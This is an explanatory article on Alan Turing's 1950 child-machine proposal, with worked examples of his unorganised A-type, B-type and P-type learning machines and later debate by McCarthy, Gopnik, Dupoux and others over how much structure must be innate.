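# Turing's Child Machine and the Idea of Educating Machines

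## Turing's 1950 proposal and the problem it was meant to solve

A child machine is a simple machine or computer program that its makers would teach until it became intelligent, much as adults bring up a child. The name and the idea come from the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950, Turing asked how a computer could be made to converse like an adult human. He suggested that programmers write something closer to a child's mind, which ought to be a far smaller job than writing an adult's, and then educate it.

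Turing came to the question as someone who designed and programmed computers. In 1936 he had described, on paper, a universal machine that could do the work of any other computing machine if given a description of that machine's rules. He spent the war breaking German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park, then joined the National Physical Laboratory in London in 1945 to design an electronic version of the universal machine. He left for Manchester University in 1948, frustrated by the delays. In June of that year, engineers at Manchester got a small experimental computer to run its first programme, which was seventeen instructions long.

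The Manchester machine was a stored-program computer, which Andrew Hodges, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, defines as one that stores and manipulates both data and instructions. In an example from Turing's 1950 paper, the digits 6809430217 could be an ordinary number or an order to add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The last two digits, 17, are the code for the operation. Since orders are stored as numbers, the machine can do arithmetic on them and so rewrite its programme while running. Turing had connected this ability to learning by February 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that he wanted "a machine that can learn from experience". He said that letting a machine alter its own instructions provided the mechanism, but did not get anyone very far by itself. The lecture is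 in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of Turing's papers edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland.

### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator uses typed questions to work out which of two unseen players is a man and which is a woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then has a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the other player is just "a man", and the machine has to pass for a human being.

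Commentators disagree about the role of the man and the woman in the game. Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treats their game as part of the scoring, so the machine does well if it fools interrogators as often as the man does. Hodges thinks their game is a poor analogy that has confused readers. This disagreement matters little to the child-machine proposal. The use of typed questions does matter, because it removes voice, appearance and physical ability from the contest and leaves conversation, on any subject the interrogator likes. In one exchange Turing imagined, the interrogator asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a winter's day" could replace "a summer's day" in its first line, and the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. A machine that can answer like that must somehow have acquired a good deal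 of knowledge about verse, weather and flattery.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questions. He offered success in the game as a criterion for thinking. Copeland stresses that it was not a definition, since a machine might think and still lose if its thinking was too unlike a person's.

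### Why programming was the obstacle

Turing spends nearly half of the paper on nine objections. In the final section, "Learning Machines", he admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. The only really satisfactory support, in his view, would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He therefore turns to what people should do now for the experiment to succeed.

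Turing (1950) thought the storage needed was manageable. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the low end, supposing that most of it held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹, at any rate against a blind man. That is half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain, and some six thousand times the Manchester machine's capacity of about 165,000, but he considered 10⁷ quite practicable with the techniques of the day. Speed was even less of a concern, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, so the remaining problem was writing the programme.

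Turing produced about a thousand digits of programme a day. At that rate, he wrote, about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years of steady work. He does not show the multiplication, but it is easy to reconstruct:

60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years = 1,095,000,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

This is just enough to fill the store. One programmer working alone would need about 2,700 years. The estimate is optimistic in assuming that the programmers take no days off (at 250 working days a year the total falls to 7.5 × 10⁸) and, as Turing himself stipulates, discard nothing they write. But it also assumes that they must write every digit in the store by hand, when a running programme would presumably need some of that space for its own working. It is adequate as a rough estimate of the task. Sixty salaries for fifty years is not an absurd budget, and Turing never calls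 the direct route impossible. He says only that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and offers the child machine as that method.

### A child programme and an education

Anyone who tries to imitate an adult mind, Turing argued, is bound to think about how that mind got into the state it is in. He noticed three components:

- the initial state of the mind, say at birth;
- the education it has had;
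- other experience, of a kind that nobody would describe as education.

To program an adult mind directly, programmers would have to write down the product of all three. Turing proposed that they write only something like the first. This splits the task in two. The *child programme* is whatever the makers build into the machine before teaching starts. The *education process* is the teaching, partly by reward and punishment and partly through language, that turns the child machine into something like an adult mind.

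Whether this saves any labour depends on two assumptions that Turing presented as guesses. He hoped that a child's brain, which he compared to a new notebook, contains so little mechanism that programmers could easily write something like it. He also assumed, "as a first approximation", that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If both are right, one upbringing replaces three thousand working years of programming, but he had no evidence for either. He also warned against expecting a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. The method would therefore probably take more than one upbringing, and he did not estimate how many.

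Turing lists "other experience" as the third component, but then divides the problem into two parts, neither of which has an obvious place for what a child learns without a teacher. He returns to experience in a talk from about 1951, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, where he describes starting with a comparatively simple machine and subjecting it to a suitable range of "experience" until it can deal with many more contingencies. Copeland supposes that an educator would probably select some of these experiences beforehand, which would make them close to education.

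### Lady Lovelace's objection

Learning also gave Turing an answer to the complaint that a computer can never do more than people tell it to do. The complaint goes back to Ada, Countess of Lovelace, and her 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned and never finished. She wrote that the engine made no claim to originality and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing observes in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word "only". Adding that word would make her claim a threat to the child machine, because if a computer can do only what somebody knows how to order, then somebody has to know and write out everything the adult mind can do, which is the job for sixty workers that the child machine was meant to avoid.

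Turing first replies to Lovelace's objection before the section on learning. The mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree had remarked in 1949 that her words did not rule out a machine with something like a conditioned reflex, which could serve as a basis for learning. Turing agreed and added that Babbage's engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine with this ability. He answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. He also wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency". People who know a set of rules do not automatically know everything that follows from them, and working out the consequences can be valuable.

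"Learning Machines" opens by returning to Lovelace, with a comparison from nuclear physics. An idea put into an ordinary machine has its effect and dies away, like the disturbance from a neutron that enters an atomic pile below the critical size. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. A few human minds behave like the large pile and turn one idea into a whole theory, and Turing asks whether a machine could do the same. He describes this passage and the one after it as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments, which seems fair.

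The learning machine gives Turing a firmer answer to Lovelace. Its makers write the child programme and its teachers choose the lessons, but its later behaviour depends on how the programme and lessons interact, and the teacher will often have little idea what is going on inside. Lovelace took for granted that people know how to order a particular result. With a learning machine they do not, though every step still follows from the machine's rules. Turing put the distinction most plainly in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He said that the machine can certainly do only what we order it to do, and that anything else would be a mechanical fault, but that we need not know the consequences of our orders when we give them.

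*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) recounts how two colleagues who spoke in the same series took other positions. Hartree held that a machine that modifies its own programme is still not thinking for itself, because a human programmer has to think out in detail the instructions for modifying the instructions. Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester, wanted to treat Lovelace's dictum "with some reserve", because even a programme of moderate length can lead to calculations whose course its author cannot predict. Hartree's point is correct and also applies to the child machine, since somebody has to write the rules by which it learns. He and Turing disagreed about what follows from that. Turing thought a machine had originated something if it did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated. His reply offers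 nothing further to a critic who thinks originality requires more than an interesting surprise.

### The texts, 1947 to 1952

The *Mind* paper is one of six texts in which Turing discussed machine intelligence. How much influence each could have had depends partly on its publication history.

| Date | Text | First audience | First in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 1947 | Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine | London Mathematical Society | 1986 |
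| Summer 1948 | *Intelligent Machinery* | National Physical Laboratory | 1968 |
| October 1950 | *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* | Readers of *Mind* | 1950 |
| About 1951 | *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* | The '51 Society, Manchester | 1959 |
| 15 May 1951 | *Can Digital Computers Think?* | BBC Third Programme | 1999 |
| 14 January 1952 | *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?* | BBC Third Programme | 1999 |

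The 1947 lecture is, as far as Copeland knows, the earliest public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing wrote the 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, after a sabbatical he took to find out whether a machine could learn from experience. It deals with what he called unorganised machines, which are largely random in construction and acquire a function through training. Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy's essay" unsuitable for publication, and it was not published until fourteen years after Turing's death. Turing gave the "heretical theory" talk to the '51 Society, which Copeland identifies as a discussion programme on BBC radio. His mother printed the text, with some errors, in her biography of him. The last of the six, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), is a broadcast discussion between Turing, Newman,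 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite.

Only the 1950 paper appeared in print during Turing's lifetime. A programmer who took up the idea of teaching a machine in the early 1950s could have got it from *Mind*, from the radio or from Turing himself, but probably not from the 1948 report, which contains his most detailed designs for machines that learn.

Turing did not use the modern vocabulary of machine learning. *Reinforcement learning* is machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. *Pre-training* is the first main stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. In this stage, the model is trained to predict very large amounts of text. *Post-training* is the next stage, in which developers shape the model's behaviour with examples and rewards. *Alignment* means getting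 an AI system to pursue the aims and respect the values that its makers or users intend.

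## The child programme: how much must be built in

Turing's plan would save labour only if the child programme were short. In 1950 he supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He added that mechanism and writing are almost synonymous from his point of view. This is close to literally true in a stored-program computer, because a lesson stored in memory can change how the machine works as well as the information it holds. The child programme would still need some mechanism, and Turing's ideas about what it might be ranged from randomly connected parts to a complete system of logic.

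### A cortex wired at random

In his 1948 report, Turing proposed that "the cortex of the infant is an unorganised machine", which training could turn into a universal machine or something like it. He liked this picture because, as Proudfoot (2017) notes in *Child machines*, he thought that producing such a network would not require a very complex system of genes. Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain*, a web page about simulations of Turing's networks, gives a more recent form of the argument, that human DNA cannot hold enough information to fix the position and connections of every nerve cell.

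Turing limited this claim to the cortex. In the same report he accepted that definite circuits control breathing, sneezing and following moving objects with the eyes, and probably the elementary analysis of shapes and sounds too. He thought the more intellectual activities were too varied to be controlled by such circuits. The French and the English, for example, speak different languages, but he didn't think this was because they had grown different language circuits.

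His simplest unorganised machine, the A-type, consists of many identical units, each with two inputs and one output. For every unit, the builder picks two units at random and connects their outputs to its inputs. A central clock keeps the units in step. At any moment each unit is in state 0 or state 1, according to one rule:

new state of a unit = 1 − (last state of its first input × last state of its second input)

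A unit therefore goes to 0 only if both its inputs were 1, and otherwise goes to 1. Turing illustrated this with five units. The table gives the wiring and the states over six moments.

| Unit | Inputs from units | Moment 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
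| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At moment 1, units 2 and 5 are both in state 1. Unit 5 takes its inputs from unit 2 and itself, so it goes to 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Every other unit has at least one input at 0 and goes to 1. The same arithmetic produces each later column. At moment 6 the column is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the same as at moment 4. Since each column depends only on the one before it, the machine will alternate between the patterns of moments 4 and 5 for ever.

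Any finite network of this kind must end up in a cycle, but the cycle can be long. Five units have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, while a hundred units have more than 10³⁰. Turing thought these machines were about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons. Large ones can behave in very complicated ways, as he remarked, but they do not learn anything.

### Connections that a teacher can set

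To make the network trainable, Turing replaced every connection in an A-type machine with a small device made of three units, which turned it into a B-type machine. Two of the units are wired to hold a constant signal, *c*, which somebody outside the network can set to 0 or 1. The third combines *c* with the incoming signal, *d*, by the usual rule and passes on 1 − *cd*. The device therefore reverses the signal if *c* is 1, and if *c* is 0 it sends out 1 whatever comes in, which in effect cuts the connection. A teacher could organise a randomly wired network without rewiring it, by choosing which connections carried signals.

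Turing claimed that B-type machines with enough units and the right settings "will do any required job", and that one could become a universal machine with a given storage capacity. He left out the proof because it was too far from his main argument. Copeland and Proudfoot found in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (1996) that the claim is false for the machine as Turing defined it. They suggest that doubters try to design a B-type circuit for "exclusive or", which should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

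This failure follows from the rule itself. Suppose two units in states *p* and *q* feed a third through these devices. If both connections are open, the third unit receives 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*, and its new state is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 1 whenever *p* or *q* is 1. If one connection is cut, the third unit copies the state of the unit still connected. If both are cut, it stays at 0. In all these cases, raising an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output, and this remains true when such units are strung together. But the output of "exclusive or" must fall from 1 to 0 when one input is already 1 and the other rises to 1.

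Either of two repairs easily fixes the limitation, though it is not known which Turing would have chosen. Copeland and Proudfoot put two of the devices on every connection, so that the second can undo the reversal made by the first. The simulations described by Compucology ran into the same limitation and fixed it by leaving some connections as plain A-type ones. Compucology calls the double device redundant and says it appears nowhere in Turing's report. The mixed network needs fewer units, and one small example computes ordinary "or" until the trainer changes a single input, after which it computes "exclusive or".

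A more serious gap is that Turing had no general procedure a teacher could use to find good settings. His claim, once repaired, is only that such settings exist. A B-type machine built from the five-unit example would have ten connections, each either open or cut, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. With fifty units there would be about 10³⁰, most of them useless. Copeland and Proudfoot report that Turing saw the lack of training methods as a central problem and planned to study it by simulating unorganised machines on a computer. By the time he had a suitable computer, at Manchester, he had moved on to the mathematics of biological growth.

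Turing anticipated later research on trainable networks, but there is no evidence that he influenced it. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network at MIT in 1954, and Frank Rosenblatt began work on his perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify patterns, in 1957. Copeland and Proudfoot found no sign that Rosenblatt had heard of Turing's unorganised machines.

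### A child with logic built in

By 1950 Turing was less committed to a random start, and wrote that opinions may vary about how complex the child machine should be. One could make it as simple as the general principles allow, or give it a complete system of logical inference "built in". In the second case, most of its store would hold definitions and propositions, each proposition with a status such as well-established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority. Some propositions would be imperatives, which trigger an action once the machine classes them as well established. In a footnote Turing changed "built in" to "programmed in", since the child machine would be a program on a digital computer, but added that it would not have to learn the logical system.

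The logic could be fairly rough. Logicians use a "hierarchy of types", which sorts classes into levels, to prevent contradictions such as the class of all classes that do not contain themselves. Turing thought the child machine might manage without one. A teacher could warn it away from dangerous inferences, much as people can be warned away from an unfenced cliff, so even this version of the machine would get some of its good sense from education.

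Muggleton (2012), in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the 1950 paper as describing three routes to AI. The first is to program everything, which would take too many programmers to be practical. The second is to build a simple machine that learns from scratch through rewards and punishments. The third is to build a machine that learns but starts with logic and background knowledge. Muggleton's own field, inductive logic programming, takes the third route. Its programs search for logical rules that, combined with what the program already knows, explain a set of examples.

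Muggleton's classification is helpful, but it is neater than Turing's original. Turing mentions direct programming mainly to reject it as too slow, and he treats the simple child and the logical child as two ends of a scale. Muggleton also includes probabilities in the last route, whereas Turing gives his propositions only labels. Turing comes closest to inductive logic programming when he remarks that the machine might produce some propositions itself "by scientific induction".

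A child machine with logic built in needs more programming before its first lesson than one that starts out like a mostly blank notebook, but its teacher can simply tell it things. Turing thought people should experiment. He did not estimate how long either programme would be, so his readers cannot tell which design is the better choice.

### How a fixed machine can learn

Turing himself raised a puzzle that applies to both versions. A machine's rules ought to describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it before, so they can never change. But when a machine learns, its rules seem to change.

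Turing argued that learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind", which are valid for a time, while the rules that govern those changes stay the same. In the B-type machine, every unit obeys the same formula before and after training, and training changes only the constant signals that open and cut the connections. In the P-type machine, pleasure and pain signals change the entries in an instruction table by a fixed method.

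Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States but did not elaborate. He presumably meant that Congress can pass and repeal any number of laws under one settled procedure. Americans can amend the Constitution too, but they do so by a method it lays down. A programmer could write a rule for improving the learning rule, and another for improving that one, but the series has to stop at something the programmer wrote.

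The child programme cannot be empty. A notebook with only blank sheets would stay blank, because it would have no rule for turning experience into writing. People still dispute how much else must be built in for that rule to work in a reasonable time.

### Improving the child by something like evolution

Turing expected to settle this by trial and error, and he matched the parts of that procedure to the parts of evolution:

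| Designing a child machine | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes of the child machine | Mutations |
| Judgement of the experimenter | Natural selection |

Turing gave two reasons to hope that the experimenter would be quicker than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter ought to notice one sooner. The experimenter also does not have to wait for helpful random changes, because anyone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

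The first reason is weakened by the need to educate each child machine before judging it. If that takes as long as bringing up a human child, one person might test only two or three generations in a career. Turing had suggested a way round this in 1948. Once computers were available, the experimenter could program the teaching as well as the pupil, leave the two running, and check on progress from time to time, like an inspector of schools.

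*Programs with Common Sense*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy, explains why the second reason matters so much. In a version preserved by the archive SAILDART (1987), it considers machines that try out arbitrary nerve nets or programs until something works. McCarthy wrote that interesting behaviour is extremely rare among them, and that a small improvement in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the net or program. He compared this to human heredity working from a set of blueprints, so that a mutation would usually produce a wart or parts that failed to meet. Turing's experimenter avoids this problem by making deliberate changes, but must first find the cause of a weakness. The cause is easier to find in a logical child, where it might be one bad proposition that a person could read, than in a thousand randomly connected units, where it might be anywhere.

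Blind search can still work on small problems. Compucology recommends a genetic algorithm, a kind of search Turing called "genetical" in 1948. To find a network that adds two binary digits, the algorithm starts with a population of randomly connected networks and scores each from 0 to 4, according to how many of the four possible sums it gets right. Better networks have more offspring, which combine features of both parents, and the cycle repeats until a network scores 4. No network is taught to add, and Compucology calls the procedure a replacement for training, so it belongs in Turing's table of evolution rather than his education process.

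### McCarthy's objection to the blank slate

McCarthy thought that evolution had put a great deal into babies over about a billion years. He had been interested in how much must be innate since at least *Locke* (1979), a draft preserved by SAILDART that asks whether a program could do without innate ideas. The philosopher John Locke held that all human knowledge comes from the senses or from reflection on one's own mental processes, and McCarthy wondered whether a computer could get its information that way.

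McCarthy (1997), in *The Well-Designed Child*, argued that what a child learns about the world is based on innate mental structure. He reasoned from what the world is like. Objects are solid, have three dimensions and last from seconds to centuries, but the senses react only to surfaces, whose appearance changes in fractions of a second, so it is hard to learn about objects by looking for patterns in sensations. These features of the world have been the same for billions of years, so no animal should have to discover them afresh. Sparks (2001), in the commentary *McCarthy*, quotes passages in which McCarthy calls a baby's starting assumptions "prejudices" that correspond to facts.

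McCarthy wanted designers to give a robot child similar prejudices. It should assume that objects continue to exist when out of sight, move continuously, have parts, and belong to kinds, such as lemons, about which there is always more to learn. It should be able to work backwards from a goal to the steps that lead to it. It would also need focused curiosity. McCarthy pointed out that the saw marks on the boards of his office wall contained as much information, in the mathematical sense, as the facts about what was for lunch, so a learner with no preference between them could spend all its time studying the marks.

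A 2007 talk by McCarthy, also called *The Well-Designed Child*, relied for evidence on an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke had repeated in 1993 with two-month-old babies. Babies look longer at things that surprise them. One group watched an object go behind a screen and another come out at the far side, with the timing of a collision, until they lost interest. The experimenters then took the screen away. Sometimes the first object hit the second and knocked it onward, and sometimes it stopped short and the second moved off anyway. The first group looked longer when the objects didn't touch. A control group that had not seen the first part looked at both versions equally long.

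McCarthy concluded that the babies had inferred a collision they could not see, and that babies have innate expectations about how things move. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, since a two-month-old has already had two months to learn from looking at things. The control group also showed no particular surprise when an object started moving without being touched, which is a slight problem for his interpretation, though perhaps everything on the stage was equally new to them.

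A defender of Turing can reply that he never proposed a completely blank slate. In 1948 he allowed the infant brain some fixed circuits, and in 1950 he offered built-in logic as an option. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) goes further and compares Turing's view with Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which children inherit a faculty that develops only through exposure to speech. On this reading, Turing thought of intelligence as a potential that experience brings out. The comparison makes Turing look less like Locke, but it leaves open McCarthy's question of how much structure the potential requires.

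A child machine may also need only a little built-in structure. A review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's view that the necessary bias can be very slight. If babies find it rewarding to look at anything arranged roughly like a face, and at movements that seem intentional, they will spend their time watching people, from whom they can learn the rest. Two such preferences would be far easier to program than everything on McCarthy's list.

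Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on both AI and child development, used a perceptron to make a similar point against Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The Daily Papert's *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* describes how the machine learned to judge certain properties of irregular patterns by a rule equivalent to a theorem of Euler's. The machine started with a general way of learning, but not the rule. The example is clever but somewhat lucky, because Euler's theorem turns a property of the whole figure into a sum of small local measurements, and a perceptron works by adding up local measurements.

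McCarthy's historical claim, that attempts to build an artificial baby and let it learn from experience had always failed, has held up least well. Large language models have since learned to converse on almost any subject, starting from random numerical settings with no built-in grammar or theory of objects. But Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, estimate that the most effective models of the time were trained on roughly a thousand times as much language as a typical child hears or reads. McCarthy also expected that learning about objects from a blank slate would take a long time, and he was probably right about that. A learner may be able to do without innate structure if it has enough data.

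### Childhood as a period of search

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who admires Turing's suggestion, thinks the important thing about children is how they explore. She notes in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* that species with longer childhoods tend to have more intelligent and flexible adults. Young brains first grow many connections and later prune them. She interprets this as evolution's way of handling a conflict between exploring (trying things that may be useless) and exploiting (getting on with what already works). Adults protect and feed children, so children can explore first.

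She describes childhood as a "high-temperature search", a term from a computer method called simulated annealing. The program makes random changes to a solution and keeps any that improve it. It also keeps a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. If Δ is 1 and T is 10, the program accepts the bad change about nine times in ten, so it explores a wide range of solutions. When T has fallen to 0.1, it accepts the same change about once in 22,000 times and settles on a solution. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on the first tolerable solution.

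In Gopnik's column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a four-year-old boy saw the clock on a tower at Berkeley and, after some thought, guessed that people had put it up there so that children could not reach it and break it. The language model GPT-3 answered that the clock was there to tell the time, but GPT-3 is an old model and its answer is poor evidence about what later ones can do. Gopnik argues more generally that children build theories of the world and seek out experiences that will improve them. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, Caroline Rowland similarly emphasises that toddlers crawl towards, handle and point at whatever interests them. Gopnik also warned, in The Irish Times' *We were surprised that the model could exhibit a pretty remarkable degree* (2024), that a model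 trained on a baby's experience may benefit from the baby's exploring without being able to explore itself.

Turing meant the child machine as a way of passing the imitation game. Gopnik's column instead presents it as a second, harder test.

Her account may be less of a problem for Turing than it seems. A falling temperature is one number in a program, and Turing recommended including a random element in a learning machine. Curiosity would take more work to build in, but perhaps not much more mechanism. The harder requirements are outside the child programme. The machine would need a long period in which its mistakes do little harm, and a world worth investigating. Turing had seen this difficulty in 1948. According to Proudfoot, he considered a robot that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself, noted the serious danger to ordinary citizens, and gave up the plan as too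 slow and impracticable.

### Whether the child is the easier one to build

The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux has questioned the comparison on which the proposal rests. In *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, Dupoux (2016) called for researchers to "reverse engineer" the infant, that is, to build a system that achieves what infants achieve, and to use the full complexity of a child's surroundings instead of toy problems. Two years later, in the lecture *Towards developmental AI*, Dupoux (2018) observed that machines already equalled people at several advanced tasks, but their learning algorithms needed orders of magnitude more data than an infant does. Engineers had reached some adult abilities before they could reproduce how a baby learns.

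Dupoux (2025) questioned Turing's proposal directly in a talk in Montreal that December, *Is it really easier to build a child AI than an adult AI?*, using language as the test case. He asks whether current learning methods, given recordings of what children hear and see, can account for the stages at which children master sounds and words. This standard is demanding because the machine has to learn from a small amount of noisy speech and progress in roughly the same order as children. The philosopher Clark Glymour had argued for a similar standard in 2000. He thought people's intelligence lies less in what they know than in the fact that they learned it, so a machine with intelligence like ours should be able to learn to converse in any language from the data available to a child.

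Turing could fairly answer that he wanted a programme short enough to write, not a reproduction of infancy, and that he expected to teach it differently from a normal child. Modern evidence supports him on length, since a fairly compact learning programme can produce adult conversation. It gives much less support to his assumption that educating such a programme would take about as much work as educating a human child, because the short programmes have so far needed enormous amounts of training.

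A short programme might still be able to learn from only as much experience as a child gets. Warstadt and Bowman propose testing this by training models that have no significant advantage over human learners. If such a model learned some part of language, that would show that the part can be learned without whatever innate knowledge the model lacked. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a different model might succeed.

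## Teaching by reward and punishment

To teach the child programme, Turing started with the method people usually associate with teaching, rewarding a pupil for doing well and punishing it for doing badly. In 1950, he defined the two signals by their effects. A punishment signal makes the machine unlikely to repeat the events that came shortly before it, while a reward signal makes the machine more likely to repeat the events that led up to it. He added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

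On this definition, a signal is not a punishment if the machine carries on exactly as before, whatever its makers call the signal. Turing had nevertheless called the signals "pain" and "pleasure" in 1948, and he joked about caning. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, thinks he used these words tongue-in-cheek, in place of duller technical terms. One could call a pain signal a cancellation instruction without losing any meaning. Proudfoot contrasts this with recent talk of "emotional" communication with robots, in which it is often unclear whether a pleasure signal means a feeling or just an input that changes behaviour. Turing said that his definitions did not require a machine to have feelings, but he did not say that a machine could never have them.

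### A machine with an unfinished table

Turing wrote in 1948 that the training of a child "depends largely on a system of rewards and punishments". He inferred that it ought to be possible to organise a machine with only two inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain. Proudfoot describes the P-type machine as Turing's way of testing this idea.

Turing described any such machine by its *character* and its *situation*. The character is what we would think of as the machine's nature, so we say the machine has changed when its character changes. The situation is its current state. Pleasure should tend to fix the character, and pain should tend to disrupt it. Turing hoped that with a sensible teacher, the machine would settle into the character the teacher wanted.

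The P-type is the one system of this kind that he worked out in detail. It is not a network like the A-type and B-type machines. Copeland and Proudfoot describe it as a modified Turing machine, without a tape and with a largely incomplete table of instructions. Its situations have numbers from 1 to N, and its character is a table with one line for each situation. Each line contains an action and a way of choosing between two possible next situations. From situation *s*, these are:

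- alternative 0: the remainder of 2*s* ÷ N
- alternative 1: the remainder of (2*s* + 1) ÷ N

A remainder of 0 counts as situation N. On some lines, a memory unit holding 0 or 1 picks the alternative. On others, the alternative is picked by a sense line, an input that the teacher can set to 0 or 1 to inform the machine without rewarding or punishing it. The maker decides which lines work in these ways when building the machine, and teaching cannot change them. The remaining lines are teachable, and each has an entry that is uncertain (U), tentative (T0 or T1) or definite (D0 or D1).

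| Entry | What the machine does when it reaches the line | Effect of pleasure | Effect of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Picks 0 or 1 at random and changes the entry to T0 or T1 | None | None |
| T0 or T1 | Takes alternative 0 or 1 | Becomes D0 or D1 | Becomes U |
| D0 or D1 | Takes alternative 0 or 1 | None | None |

The machine therefore fills in its own table by guessing. Each guess stays in the table as a tentative entry until the teacher sends a pleasure or pain signal. Pleasure makes all the tentative entries permanent, and pain erases them. Turing suggested keeping the table on a sheet of paper, with tentative entries in pencil and definite ones in ink.

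### A short run by hand

Turing's example has five situations, one memory unit and one sense line. The last two columns of this table come from applying his formula with N = 5.

| Situation | Visible action | What picks the alternative | Next situation if 0 | Next situation if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Teachable entry | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B, and sets the memory unit to 1 | Teachable entry | 4 | 5 |
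| 3 | B | Teachable entry | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A, and sets the memory unit to 0 | Sense line | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | Memory unit | 5 | 1 |

The memory unit has no effect on the machine's behavior. The machine can enter situation 5 only from situation 2, which sets the unit to 1, so situation 5 always leads to situation 1.

Suppose the machine starts in situation 3 with all three teachable entries uncertain. It performs action B and finds no instruction about where to go next, so it takes a random digit, 0. Twice 3 plus 0 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the machine writes T0 on line 3 and moves to situation 1. There it performs A and takes another random digit, 1. Twice 1 plus 1 is 3, so it writes T1 on line 1 and returns to situation 3. The rest of the run follows in the same way, and its situations and visible actions match those Turing printed.

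| Moment | Situation | Action | What picked the alternative | Alternative | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | Chance | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | Chance | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B | T0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | T1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | B | T0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | A | T1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | B | T0 (the teacher then gives pain) | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | A | Chance | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | B | Chance | 0 | 4 |
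| 10 | 4 | A | Sense line | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | A | Sense line | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | A | Sense line | 0 | 3 |
| 13 | 3 | B | Chance | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 2 | B | T0 | 0 | 4 |

After two guesses, the machine goes back and forth between situations 3 and 1, and an observer sees BABABAB. It would do this forever if nobody interfered, because both entries now have a value and it no longer guesses. The pain after moment 7 turns both entries back to U. At moment 8, the machine has to guess on line 1, gets 0 instead of 1, and leaves the loop.

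The machine escaped the cycle partly by luck, because pain did not determine where it went next. If the next two random digits had been 1 and 0, which happens one time in four, the machine would have gone straight back into the same cycle and the teacher would have had to punish it again.

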